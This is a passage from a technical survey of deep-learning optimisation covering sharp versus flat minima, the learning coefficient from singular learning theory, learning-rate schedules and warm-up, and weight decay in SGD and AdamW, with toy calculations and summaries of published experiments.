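A simpler explanation is that large batches mean fewer updates per epoch. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry traced the generalisation gap to this difference and eliminated it by adjusting the number of updates, according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021). Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up, and trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. Geiping and colleagues closed most of the gap in full-batch training by training longer and clipping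 gradients.

### The same function at any sharpness

The sharpness of the toy loss ½(uv − 1)² can change while the predictions stay the same, as in the drift under label noise. The sharpness is 2 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), where uv is also 1.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the same problem affects networks of rectified linear units. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the function unchanged. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, this rescaling can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. The volume of the connected low-loss region also fails as a measure of flatness, because it is infinite at every minimum of these networks. In the toy loss, for example, the region with loss below ε is a strip around the curve uv = 1, and its area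 between u = 1 and u = U is 2√(2ε) ln U, which grows without limit as U increases.

The toy loss also shows the mistake in the argument from displaced surfaces. If the correct output on the test data is 1.1 instead of 1, both networks have a test loss of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. The nearest weights that give 1.1 are about 0.07 away from (1, 1) but only 0.01 away from (10, 0.1). The sharper minimum is displaced less, which cancels the effect of its sharpness on the test loss.

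The description-length argument works better for this example. At (1, 1), varying each weight by 0.05 changes the output by about 0.1. At (10, 0.1), the same change in output allows u to vary by 0.5 and v by 0.005. The product of the tolerances is 0.0025 in both cases, so the two descriptions are equally long. But the lengths match only because there is one weight on each side of the hidden unit. If a unit has 100 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones shortens the description by 90 bits without changing the function.

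Flatness can therefore explain generalisation only where it varies with the function the network computes. Sharpness may still be informative among the networks that training produces. Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp minima by rescaling the weights, and training from ordinary starting weights may not produce weights that are so unbalanced.

### Does sharpness predict test error?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) compared many small image classifiers trained with different settings. According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023), some measures of sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation in that study, but the standard definitions did not. Dziugaite et al. (2020) criticised the 2019 study's method because it could hide cases where a measure fails.

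Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested larger models using adaptive sharpness, which avoids the rescaling objection. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in the loss when each weight can change by at most a fixed fraction of its own size. On the toy loss, increasing both weights by 1% changes the output from 1 to 1.0201 whether training ended at (1, 1) or at (10, 0.1).

The first group was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Adaptive sharpness did not identify the better models. When measured with its simplest version, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger collection of images, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with varying settings. Sharpness did not predict which of these did best on ImageNet, and the sharper ones did better on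 drawings and other unusual images.

The language test used 50 copies of BERT, an early transformer for text, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences. On one set of sentences built to expose reliance on superficial rules, their error ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, on a scale from −1 (error always falls as sharpness rises) to 1 (error always rises with sharpness).

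These transformers had not all reached zero training error, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, lower sharpness was associated with lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

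Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, which may explain the mixed results. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet that starts from random weights, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage useful features from pretraining, so the flatter model can do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

### Which functions are flat?

The answer depends on both the data and the definition of sharpness. Suppose each coefficient in the earlier two-weight problem is now a product of two weights, β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂. A perfect fit still requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. Splitting each coefficient evenly between its two weights gives the lowest sharpness for a given fit. Adaptive sharpness does not depend on the split. It is defined here as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after multiplying each entry by the sizes of the two weights it refers to.

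| Perfect fit (β₁, β₂) | Lowest sharpness | Adaptive sharpness | Prediction for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| (2.5, 1.25) | 15 | 25 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | 18 | 34 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 20 | 50 | 0 |

Of the four fits, (5, 0) has the lowest ordinary sharpness and (2.5, 1.25) has the lowest adaptive sharpness. Gradient descent from very small weights approaches (0, 2.5), which has the highest ordinary sharpness. If only the second feature matters, (0, 2.5) is correct and the flattest fit is badly wrong.

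Andriushchenko and colleagues use the same kind of network to show that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, one form of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is a good guide to generalisation when most of the true coefficients are zero. Another form equals the largest absolute value, which is more suitable when the true coefficients are spread over many features. When they trained 200 such networks on a task with 90% of the true coefficients at zero, even the sum, the appropriate measure for that task, had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

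### Training for flatness

Correlations cannot show whether making a network flatter improves it, so researchers have also trained networks for flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each step first moves a distance ρ uphill, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient at the original position:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρ ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

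On the toy loss near (2, 0.5), each SAM step shrinks u² − v² by a fraction of about 2ηρ². With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, halving this difference takes roughly 3,400 steps. SAM therefore drifts towards (1, 1) as label-noise SGD does, but without any noise. The output again stays the same.

SAM often improves accuracy in larger networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues cite this success as one reason to take sharpness seriously. They mention evidence that it helps vision transformers in particular. It also seems to matter that SAM measures sharpness on small groups of training examples rather than on the full training set. But SAM changes the whole path of training, so lower sharpness at the end need not be the reason accuracy improves. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) argue along these lines in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, which finds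 settings where the flattest solution fails to generalise.

### Volume instead of curvature

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how much of weight space gives a nearly optimal fit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces the idea with the loss a²b², where both weights lie between −1 and 1. This loss is zero along both axes, so the region with loss below ε is a cross. For an ordinary bowl, a² + b², the region is a disc. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100, but the cross's area shrinks only from 0.224 to 0.032, a factor of about 7.

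In general, the volume of weights with loss below ε behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It equals d/2 for a bowl with d weights and is smaller when near-optimal weights are more plentiful. For the cross, λ is ½ instead of 1, and m is 2. The local learning coefficient is the same exponent for a small neighbourhood of one solution. A low value often comes from unused structure. If all the weights out of a hidden unit are zero, for example, the weights into it can change freely.

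The rescaling objection does not apply to this measure. Near (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the low-loss region of the toy loss is a strip whose width shrinks like √ε, so λ is ½ at both points. The strip is narrower at the second point, but that affects only the constant c. Measuring volume within a small neighbourhood also avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found.

Watanabe's theorems connect λ to generalisation in Bayesian learning, which averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights instead of picking one set. The learner starts with a prior probability for every set and updates these probabilities with the data. The average uses the updated probabilities, called the posterior. If the model can represent the source of the data exactly, and some technical conditions hold, the expected error of this average after n examples is approximately λ/n.

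Volume matters to this learner because the probability of a region is a sum over all the weights in it. For two regions U and V, whose best weights have expected losses ℓ_U and ℓ_V, the log-odds are approximately

log [p(U)/p(V)] ≈ n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that a simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one when data are limited. If U's learning coefficient is 20 lower but its loss is 0.1 higher per example, this formula favours U up to about 1,460 examples, after which the difference in loss dominates.

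SGD follows one path from one starting point rather than adding up probability over a region, so it may never reach the region with the most volume. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the weights it finds need not be the most probable ones. Levine calls it a central open problem whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way as a method that does add up probability.

### Can SGD imitate a Bayesian learner?

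Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, describes how noise could create a similar preference. For the loss x₁⁴x₂², which is again zero along both axes, the valley around the line x₂ = 0 widens as x₁ approaches zero, so random movement carries the weights towards the wider part. As the learning rate shrinks, this acts like a pull of strength 2/x₁ towards the origin. According to Larsson's heuristic analysis, once the weights reach the origin they continue along the line x₁ = 0, where λ is ¼ instead of ½, and never leave it.

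For general smooth losses of this type, he derives a candidate for the limiting motion, which favours regions with a lower learning coefficient, but he does not prove that training converges to this motion. The analysis also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not generally true of minibatch noise, and it does not cover rectified linear units.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training with SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the local learning coefficient affects how easily the weights spread. If training reaches a steady state in some region, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where D measures the speed of diffusion there. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)). The first expression is the second raised to the power 1/(nD), so SGD samples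 from a tempered posterior, which concentrates more or less strongly on low-loss weights than the original. Since D differs between regions, SGD can be more likely to end up in places that are easy to reach than in places with a higher posterior probability.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD visited the clusters in different proportions from those of an approximate posterior, but after the correction the proportions nearly matched. However, they chose the length scale that D depends on by checking which value fitted the SGD results, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would be. Their theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and does not cover Adam.

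They also continued training three small language models, with about 1, 15 and 33 million weights, on their original data. The distance the weights travelled closely fitted a power of time, t^(s/2λ), where s describes how quickly training spreads through weight space. But they calculated s from the slope of the fitted curve, so the fit does not test whether λ controls the movement. The theory predicts that s is at most λ, which here means only that the weights spread no faster than in a random walk.

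Other work on language models uses the local learning coefficient to detect internal structure. Researchers estimate the coefficient by adding noise to training near a finished solution and recording how much the loss rises. With 10,000 examples, the standard noise level and an average rise of 0.005 per example, the estimate is 10,000 × 0.005 / ln 10,000, or about 5.4. Levine reports that such estimates jump at certain points when training small networks, apparently as new internal structure forms. Levine also reports that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. This use of the coefficient does not require SGD to behave like a Bayesian learner, and it does not establish that solutions with a lower coefficient generalise better.

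## Learning-rate schedules: large early, small late

Most of the learning rates compared so far stayed fixed during training. In practice, engineers change the rate on a schedule. Most schedules begin with a warm-up, which raises the rate from near zero to a peak. A constant schedule then stays at the peak. Linear and cosine schedules lower the rate over the rest of training, along a straight line or half a cosine wave. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the peak for most of training and lowers the rate only near the end.

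The table shows the learning rate as a percentage of its peak. Each decaying schedule ends at 10%, and warmup-stable-decay decays over the last quarter of training.

| Training done after warm-up (%) | Constant | Linear | Cosine | Warmup-stable-decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 78 | 87 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| 75 | 100 | 33 | 23 | 100 |
| 87.5 | 100 | 21 | 13 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

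### Why warm up?

In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) observe that curvature is high early in training, when the loss is high. They bound it by a + b(L − L*), where L is the loss and L* is its lowest possible value. Under this bound, the stability threshold allows learning rates up to about 2/(a + b(L − L*)), a limit that rises as the loss falls. With a = 10 and b = 20, the limit is 0.018 when the loss is 5 above its minimum and 0.1 when it is 0.5 above.

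Warm-up can also offset a peak rate that is slightly too high. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the peak rate times the curvature is 2.2 in some direction, so that every step at the peak makes the error there 1.2 times as large. The lower rates during warm-up shrink the error, sometimes almost to nothing in one step. According to the formula in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), this shrinkage outweighs the later growth if warm-up takes at least 17% of all steps. In a real network, the curvature can also fall enough to stop the growth.

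### Why the loss drops when the rate falls

Consider one steep direction with curvature h, and let the gradient noise along it have variance σ². Each step multiplies the displacement from the valley floor by 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise of variance η²σ². The two effects balance when the average loss is above the floor by

ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

With h = 10 and σ = 1, this excess is 0.05 at η = 0.1 and 0.0026 at η = 0.01. After the rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap between the excess and its new level shrinks by 19% per step and is almost gone after 20 steps. On a loss curve that covers thousands of steps, this looks like a sudden fall.

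The high rate is still useful before then because it moves the weights faster along the valley floor. In a gentle direction with curvature 0.01, each step covers 0.1% of the remaining distance at η = 0.1 but only 0.01% at η = 0.01. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) therefore describes the loss as a river valley, and derives the same proportionality between η and excess loss for many steep directions at once. Full-batch training has no gradient noise, but at the edge of stability the weights swing across the valley, which also raises the loss. These swings die out when a lower rate raises the stability threshold.

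The early learning rate affects where a neural network's training ends up, as well as how fast it gets there. On a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, it would affect only the speed, because any schedule that ends with a low enough rate for long enough leads to the same place. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The low-rate network was ahead on both training and validation accuracy until epoch 60, when the researchers first lowered the rate. The high-rate network then overtook it on validation accuracy.

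### Two patterns, learned in a different order

To explain this, Li and colleagues constructed a dataset in which each input has two parts, and either part can reveal the label:

- The linear pattern consists of d random numbers, and the label depends on which side of a flat boundary they fall. A linear classifier can fit it, but the numbers vary in so many directions that finding the boundary takes many examples.
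- The nonlinear pattern points in one of three nearly identical directions. The middle direction has one label and the outer two have the other, so no linear classifier can separate them. A network can do it with two hidden units, and needs few examples because the pattern hardly varies.

In the simplest version, 20% of the examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% only the nonlinear one, and 60% both.

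A network that starts with a high learning rate learns the linear pattern first, because the nonlinear pattern requires a precise arrangement of which hidden units are active for which inputs, and large noisy steps keep breaking that arrangement. The network therefore learns the linear pattern from all the examples that contain it, which make up 80% of the total. Once the rate falls, it learns the nonlinear pattern without losing the linear one.

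A network that starts with a low learning rate quickly memorises the nonlinear pattern. It then classifies the examples with both patterns correctly, so they produce almost no gradient, and the network can learn the linear pattern only from the 20% of examples that lack the nonlinear one. Lowering the rate later can't fix this, because the network already fits its training data.

The formal theorem uses a more extreme mixture. Of N = d/κ² examples, about a fraction p = κ²/2 contain only the linear pattern. For κ = 0.1, there are 100 examples per dimension, but only half an example per dimension has the linear pattern alone. The low-rate network's test error is at least a constant times p, while the high-rate network's is at most on the order of pκ, up to a logarithmic factor. For κ = 0.1, the gap is roughly tenfold, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues prove this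 for a very wide two-layer network with a fixed output layer and weight decay, and they add equal noise in every direction instead of using minibatches.

Another experiment tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch that revealed the label. The patches were hard to separate but varied little, like the nonlinear pattern. About 16% of the images showed only the patch, 64% showed a patch on a normal photograph, and 20% had no patch. The low-rate network learned the patch almost at once, whereas the high-rate network did not learn it until the rate fell. On photographs without a patch, the low-rate network reached 70% accuracy, compared with about 83% when trained on the ordinary dataset. A third network, trained at a low rate with noise added inside the network, also learned the patch only after the noise decreased. This suggests that the high rate works at least partly through noise.

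The high rate helped in these cases because it delayed learning of the pattern that was less useful for the test. If the easily fitted pattern had been the misleading one, the same order of learning could have hurt test performance.

### Sparse features on the plateau

While the learning rate is high, the training loss often stops falling. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) that networks keep changing during this plateau. The longer the researchers kept the rate high, the lower the test error was after they reduced the rate.

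One study measured the average share of a layer's units that are active on an input, counting units with nearly identical activations as one. In DenseNets trained on images without weight decay, the share in layers near the output was typically 50–60% with low learning rates and 10–20% with high ones. On CIFAR-100, test error was 60% with a low rate and 35% with a high one. These figures come from a basic set-up, but the pattern was similar with momentum and data augmentation.

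The proposed mechanism extends the account of label noise to an earlier stage of training. For squared loss, an SGD step on a single example is exactly a full-batch step with random errors added to the labels, and the variance of those errors is proportional to the loss. A high learning rate keeps the weights bouncing between the sides of a valley in the loss, so the loss stays high and the noise continues.

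In a diagonal linear network with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, the noise in each of the weights uᵢ and vᵢ is proportional to the other. Random changes proportional to a quantity tend to shrink it, since raising a number by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves 99% of it. The gradient restores the coefficients needed to fit the data, while the others decay towards zero. When the learning rate falls, the network converges to a sparse fit.

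Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with 80 examples and 200 coefficients, 20 of them truly nonzero. A longer plateau gave a sparser solution and a lower test loss. SGD with a low learning rate did not produce the plateau, and full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution. The effect therefore needed both noise and a high rate.

The mechanism is a conjecture for deeper networks. The researchers also leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images. The bias can also become too strong. In a small regression task, very high rates prevented the network from fitting all the training points. In some experiments, training reached a plateau only with a warm-up. Besides stabilising training, warm-up may therefore strengthen the bias by making higher rates usable.

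### Language models trained without decay

All of these experiments used SGD or a similar algorithm, and the image networks saw the same pictures many times. In the one-pass experiments by Vyas and colleagues, early noise had little lasting effect on a language model's loss or predictions. For language models, the clearest evidence concerns the end of the schedule, and the effect appears only after further training.

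In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) used AdamW to train models with 1 and 8 billion weights on hundreds of billions of tokens. At each size, one model kept a constant learning rate after warm-up, and six others followed a linear, cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedule that lowered the rate to either 10% of its peak or zero. The researchers then trained every model further on example instructions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), trying the same range of learning rates for each.

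| Model | Schedule | Validation loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Constant | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1B | Best with decay | 2.360 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| 8B | Constant | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8B | Best with decay | 1.992 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

The decay rows show the best result in each column, so they combine results from different schedules. The tests before and after fine-tuning also differ, so a fall from one column to the next does not mean a model got worse.

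The constant learning rate gave the highest loss in pretraining but the best average score after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a mid-training stage on selected data, and when they trained a 1B model on two trillion tokens. In those experiments, the model trained without decay scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than the best model trained with it.

These margins are small, and the tables give one score per schedule with no error bars. The benchmark scores before fine-tuning were also less one-sided than the losses, since the undecayed 8B model beat all four linear and cosine models. The undecayed 8B model's advantage also shifted between tests. Without mid-training, it led on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. With mid-training, it scored 64.1 there, against 69.7 for the best decayed model, and made up the difference mainly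 on mathematics and reading comprehension.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related effects on forgetting, the loss of pretrained abilities during fine-tuning. The experiments varied the length of the learning-rate decay when pretraining a model with 60 million weights, which was then fine-tuned on computer code. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest pretraining loss. But the shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning the code and keeping a low loss on the original text. Higher peak rates also improved this trade-off, even when they made the pretrained model worse.

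Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, conclude that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes a language model sharper, and that the added sharpness worsens forgetting during fine-tuning. In full-batch training, sharpness rises to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They note that several studies are consistent with language models following this pattern, but that there is no definitive proof.

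The evidence suggests that the schedule affects how a model responds to later training. It also shows that pretraining loss is an unreliable way to choose a schedule for a model that will be fine-tuned. A similar problem occurs with weight decay. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the best pretrained model was not always the best after fine-tuning.

### Is flatness the reason?

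The usual explanation is that decay lets the weights settle into a sharper region, where the changes made by fine-tuning do more damage. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and the pretraining gradient is close to zero, the pretraining loss rises by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where H is the Hessian and κ now stands for the curvature in the direction of Δ. For a move of length 0.2, the rise is 0.04 if the curvature is 2 and 0.12 if it is 6.

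Yano and colleagues measured the trace of the Hessian in the 1B models. The trace rose as the learning rate fell, and ended about two to three times higher in the decayed models than in the undecayed one. Across the schedules, its correlation with the score after fine-tuning was −0.709. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The trace averages over all directions, whereas the formula depends on the direction that fine-tuning takes. Rescaling a network can also change the trace without changing any predictions.

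Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they also changed sharpness without changing the schedule. They pretrained the 60-million-weight model with SAM, then fine-tuned it on code until it reached the same loss as an ordinary model. Its loss on the original text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. SAM also reduced forgetting when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so slower pretraining does not explain the benefit. But SAM changes more than sharpness, and the approximation above holds only for small moves.

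The fine-tuning rate also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each, and those trained at higher rates lost more general ability at the same fine-tuning loss. In a diagonal network, a high rate removed pretrained coefficients that the new task did not use. Similar pruning helps a network trained from scratch, but here it destroys useful coefficients. In the experiments by Yano and colleagues, the 1B model pretrained without learning-rate decay did best with a fine-tuning rate of 0.0003, while every 1B model pretrained with decay did best with 0.0001. This fits the idea that the model pretrained without decay could tolerate larger changes.

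One of their results fits the explanation less well. If flatness mainly protects what a model learned in pretraining, the benefit should be visible on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Yet after fine-tuning without a mid-training stage, a decayed model had the best MMLU score at each size, by 0.8 points at 1B parameters and 1.0 at 8B. The decayed models may have known more before fine-tuning.

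Part of the reversal could also come from the fine-tuning schedule, which lowered the learning rate to zero along a cosine. This was the undecayed models' first decay, and it could have removed noise left over from pretraining. That could explain how they caught up, but not why they finished ahead.

Averaging can also remove that noise. If a model's positions at ten well-separated moments scatter independently around the valley floor, their average has a tenth of the variance and, on a quadratic loss, a tenth of the excess loss. In *WSM*, Tian et al. (2026) replaced learning-rate decay with merging, keeping the rate constant and combining saved copies of the model. With high-quality data in the final stage, this beat warmup-stable-decay by 5.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the advantage extended to supervised fine-tuning.

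## Weight decay

The learning-rate schedule also changes the strength of weight decay, because each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 0.1, a step removes 0.01% of every weight when the learning rate η is 0.001, and 0.001% when it has fallen to 0.0001. For SGD, this shrinkage is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, but for Adam the two have different effects.

### Why AdamW separates the decay

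If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, with typical gradients of size 1 and 0.01, and let λ = 0.001. The penalty adds 0.001 to both gradients. After the division, it pulls the first weight towards zero by 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η. The penalty therefore shrinks weights with large gradients much less than weights with small ones.

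Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed applying the shrinkage separately:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η m / (√v + ε)

This is AdamW, and it shrinks both weights by the same fraction. (Loshchilov and Hutter left out the factor η, so their λ corresponds to ηλ here.) They prove that no L2 coefficient can reproduce this update unless the optimiser rescales every weight equally. If Adam always divided the gradient of weight wᵢ by the same number sᵢ, then AdamW would be minimising

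L(w) + (λ/2) Σ sᵢwᵢ²

which penalises weights with large gradients more heavily. In the two-weight problem, the second gradient is always twice the first, so the penalty is proportional to w₁² + 2w₂². When λ is small, the best fit is then close to (1.67, 1.67), whereas an ordinary L2 penalty leads to (1, 2) with any optimiser that converges. In practice, Adam's divisors change at every step, so the formula is only a guide.

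To compare the two methods, Loshchilov and Hutter trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with many combinations of learning rate and decay. Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were about the same as with no penalty. With decoupled decay (AdamW), they were substantially better and rivalled SGD's. In runs of up to 1,800 epochs, AdamW reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam. It also had lower test error at similar training loss, so better optimisation does not explain the whole gain.

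### The time scale of decay

Decay also determines how long an update continues to affect the weights. After k steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^k of it is left, which is close to e^(−ηλk). The time scale is therefore

τ = 1/(ηλ)

For a learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 0.1, the decay timescale 1/(ηλ) is 10,000 steps. An update keeps 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and 5% after 30,000. The initial weights shrink at the same rate.

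Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, describe the weights as a moving average of past updates. If u is the rescaled gradient m/√v, the AdamW update is

w ← (1 − ηλ) w + ηλ · (−u/λ)

so each step replaces a small fraction of the average with a new value. This suggests a rule for longer runs, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) restates: with K times as much data, and so K times as many steps, divide λ by K. The average then covers the same share of training. Loshchilov and Hutter had also found that longer runs need less decay, but they suggested dividing by √K, on the basis of a few experiments.

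One result favours the first rule. For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained a roughly billion-weight OLMo-2 model on 20 and on 140 tokens per weight. Validation loss was lowest at λ = 0.6 with 20 tokens per weight and at λ = 0.1 with 140. Dividing 0.6 by seven, the ratio of the token counts, gives 0.09, while dividing it by √7 gives 0.23. However, they tried only four values of λ in the longer run and used a different learning-rate schedule.

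### Slower outputs and sparser products

Small weights limit how fast a model's output can change. In a linear model with weights w, moving the input by δ changes the output by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. If the input moves by 0.1, the output can change by at most about 0.22 with the weights (1, 2) and by 0.5 with (5, 0). A similar bound for a network of rectified linear units multiplies the norms of the layers together, so shrinking each of three weight matrices by 10% lowers the bound by 27%. A network can stay far below this bound, though, so smaller norms don't guarantee a smoother function.

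In layered networks, decay can also favour sparse solutions. Suppose a coefficient c is the product of two weights, u and v. Their squares satisfy

u² + v² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2|uv|

For a given product c = uv, the sum u² + v² is smallest when u and v have equal magnitude, and its minimum is 2|c|. The L2 penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) then equals λ|c|, so penalizing the squares of two factors acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product. The gradient of this penalty stays the same size as c approaches zero, whereas the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks to zero.

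The table shows the difference for λ = 0.1 and a loss of ½(c − a)², where a is the value of c that fits the data exactly.

| Exact fit a | Decay on c itself | Decay on its two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.818 | 1.9 |

In the two-weight problem with λ = 0.1, decay on the coefficients gives (0.98, 1.96). If each coefficient is instead a product of two weights and decay applies to those weights, the best solution is (0, 2.475). Gradient descent without decay came near this sparse solution only when the initial weights were tiny. A preference for sparse solutions can help or hurt on out-of-distribution inputs, depending on which feature is the right one.

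Decay also balances the two factors. In the toy loss ½(uv − 1)², with error r, the exact rule for gradient descent becomes

u² − v² ← [(1 − ηλ)² − η²r²] (u² − v²)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, decay alone halves the difference in about 6,900 steps, even if the error is zero, so the weights drift from (2, 0.5) towards the flattest fit near (1, 1), as they do under label noise. This slow movement after the data are fitted is also part of a common explanation of delayed generalisation.

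The same argument applies to matrices. In a transformer, an attention layer computes how much one token should draw on another from the product of two learned matrices, the query and key matrices. Han and colleagues cite a result by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) that an L2 penalty on the two factors in effect penalizes the sum of the product's singular values. Such a penalty pushes some singular values to zero, which lowers the product's rank, the number of independent directions it uses.

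Han and colleagues tested for this sparsity effect in OLMo-2 models trained with AdamW on 20 tokens per weight. At the usual weight decay of λ = 0.1, the effect was weak, and the query-key product had nearly full rank. At λ = 1.0, its rank was roughly half as large, but another product in the same layers, which carries information between tokens, still had nearly full rank.

### Layers where scale does not matter

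Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. If such a layer follows a weight matrix, doubling the weights leaves the normalised output unchanged. Weight decay therefore can't simplify the function by shrinking these weights, but it affects training in another way.

Suppose L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Doubling w then halves the gradient, because the same change in direction now requires moving twice as far. An SGD step turns w a quarter as far, since the step is half as long and w is twice as long. The effective learning rate, which controls how fast the direction changes, is therefore η/‖w‖² for SGD. For Adam it is η/‖w‖, because rescaling the gradient hardly changes the size of Adam's steps.

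The loss does not change when w grows or shrinks, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, every SGD step lengthens the weights, while decay shortens them:

‖w‖² ← (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Without decay, the norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. With decay, the two effects balance when

η‖g‖/‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

At this balance, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step turns the weights by about 0.01 radians. Halving η and doubling λ gives the same angle, because the angle depends only on the product ηλ.

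### Many passes over images

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether decay helps by penalising large weights or by changing how training proceeds. They first trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-5m, from 10,000 to five million images. They fixed the total amount of training, so the network saw the smallest subset 500 times and the full set once. Decay lowered test error in both cases, although with many passes the network still fit every training example.

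They then trained the network on CIFAR-10 by SGD with λ = 0.01 and learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. After 250 epochs, they set every rate to 0.001. All three networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same penalised loss. But only the high initial rates gave the lowest test errors, and a preference for small final weights cannot explain that difference.

D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay helps by maintaining gradient noise. Without decay, the weights of a classifier that separates its training examples keep growing, and the gradients of individual examples shrink. For an example with margin u under the logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to u has size 1/(1 + e^u), which is 0.119 for u = 2 and 0.0025 for u = 6. Tripling the margin from 2 to 6 therefore cuts the square of the slope, which sets the variance of the noise, by a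 factor of about 2,300. Decay stops the weights from growing, so the loss levels off and the noise persists.

They conjecture that the average of the noisy training path then approaches a low point of

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

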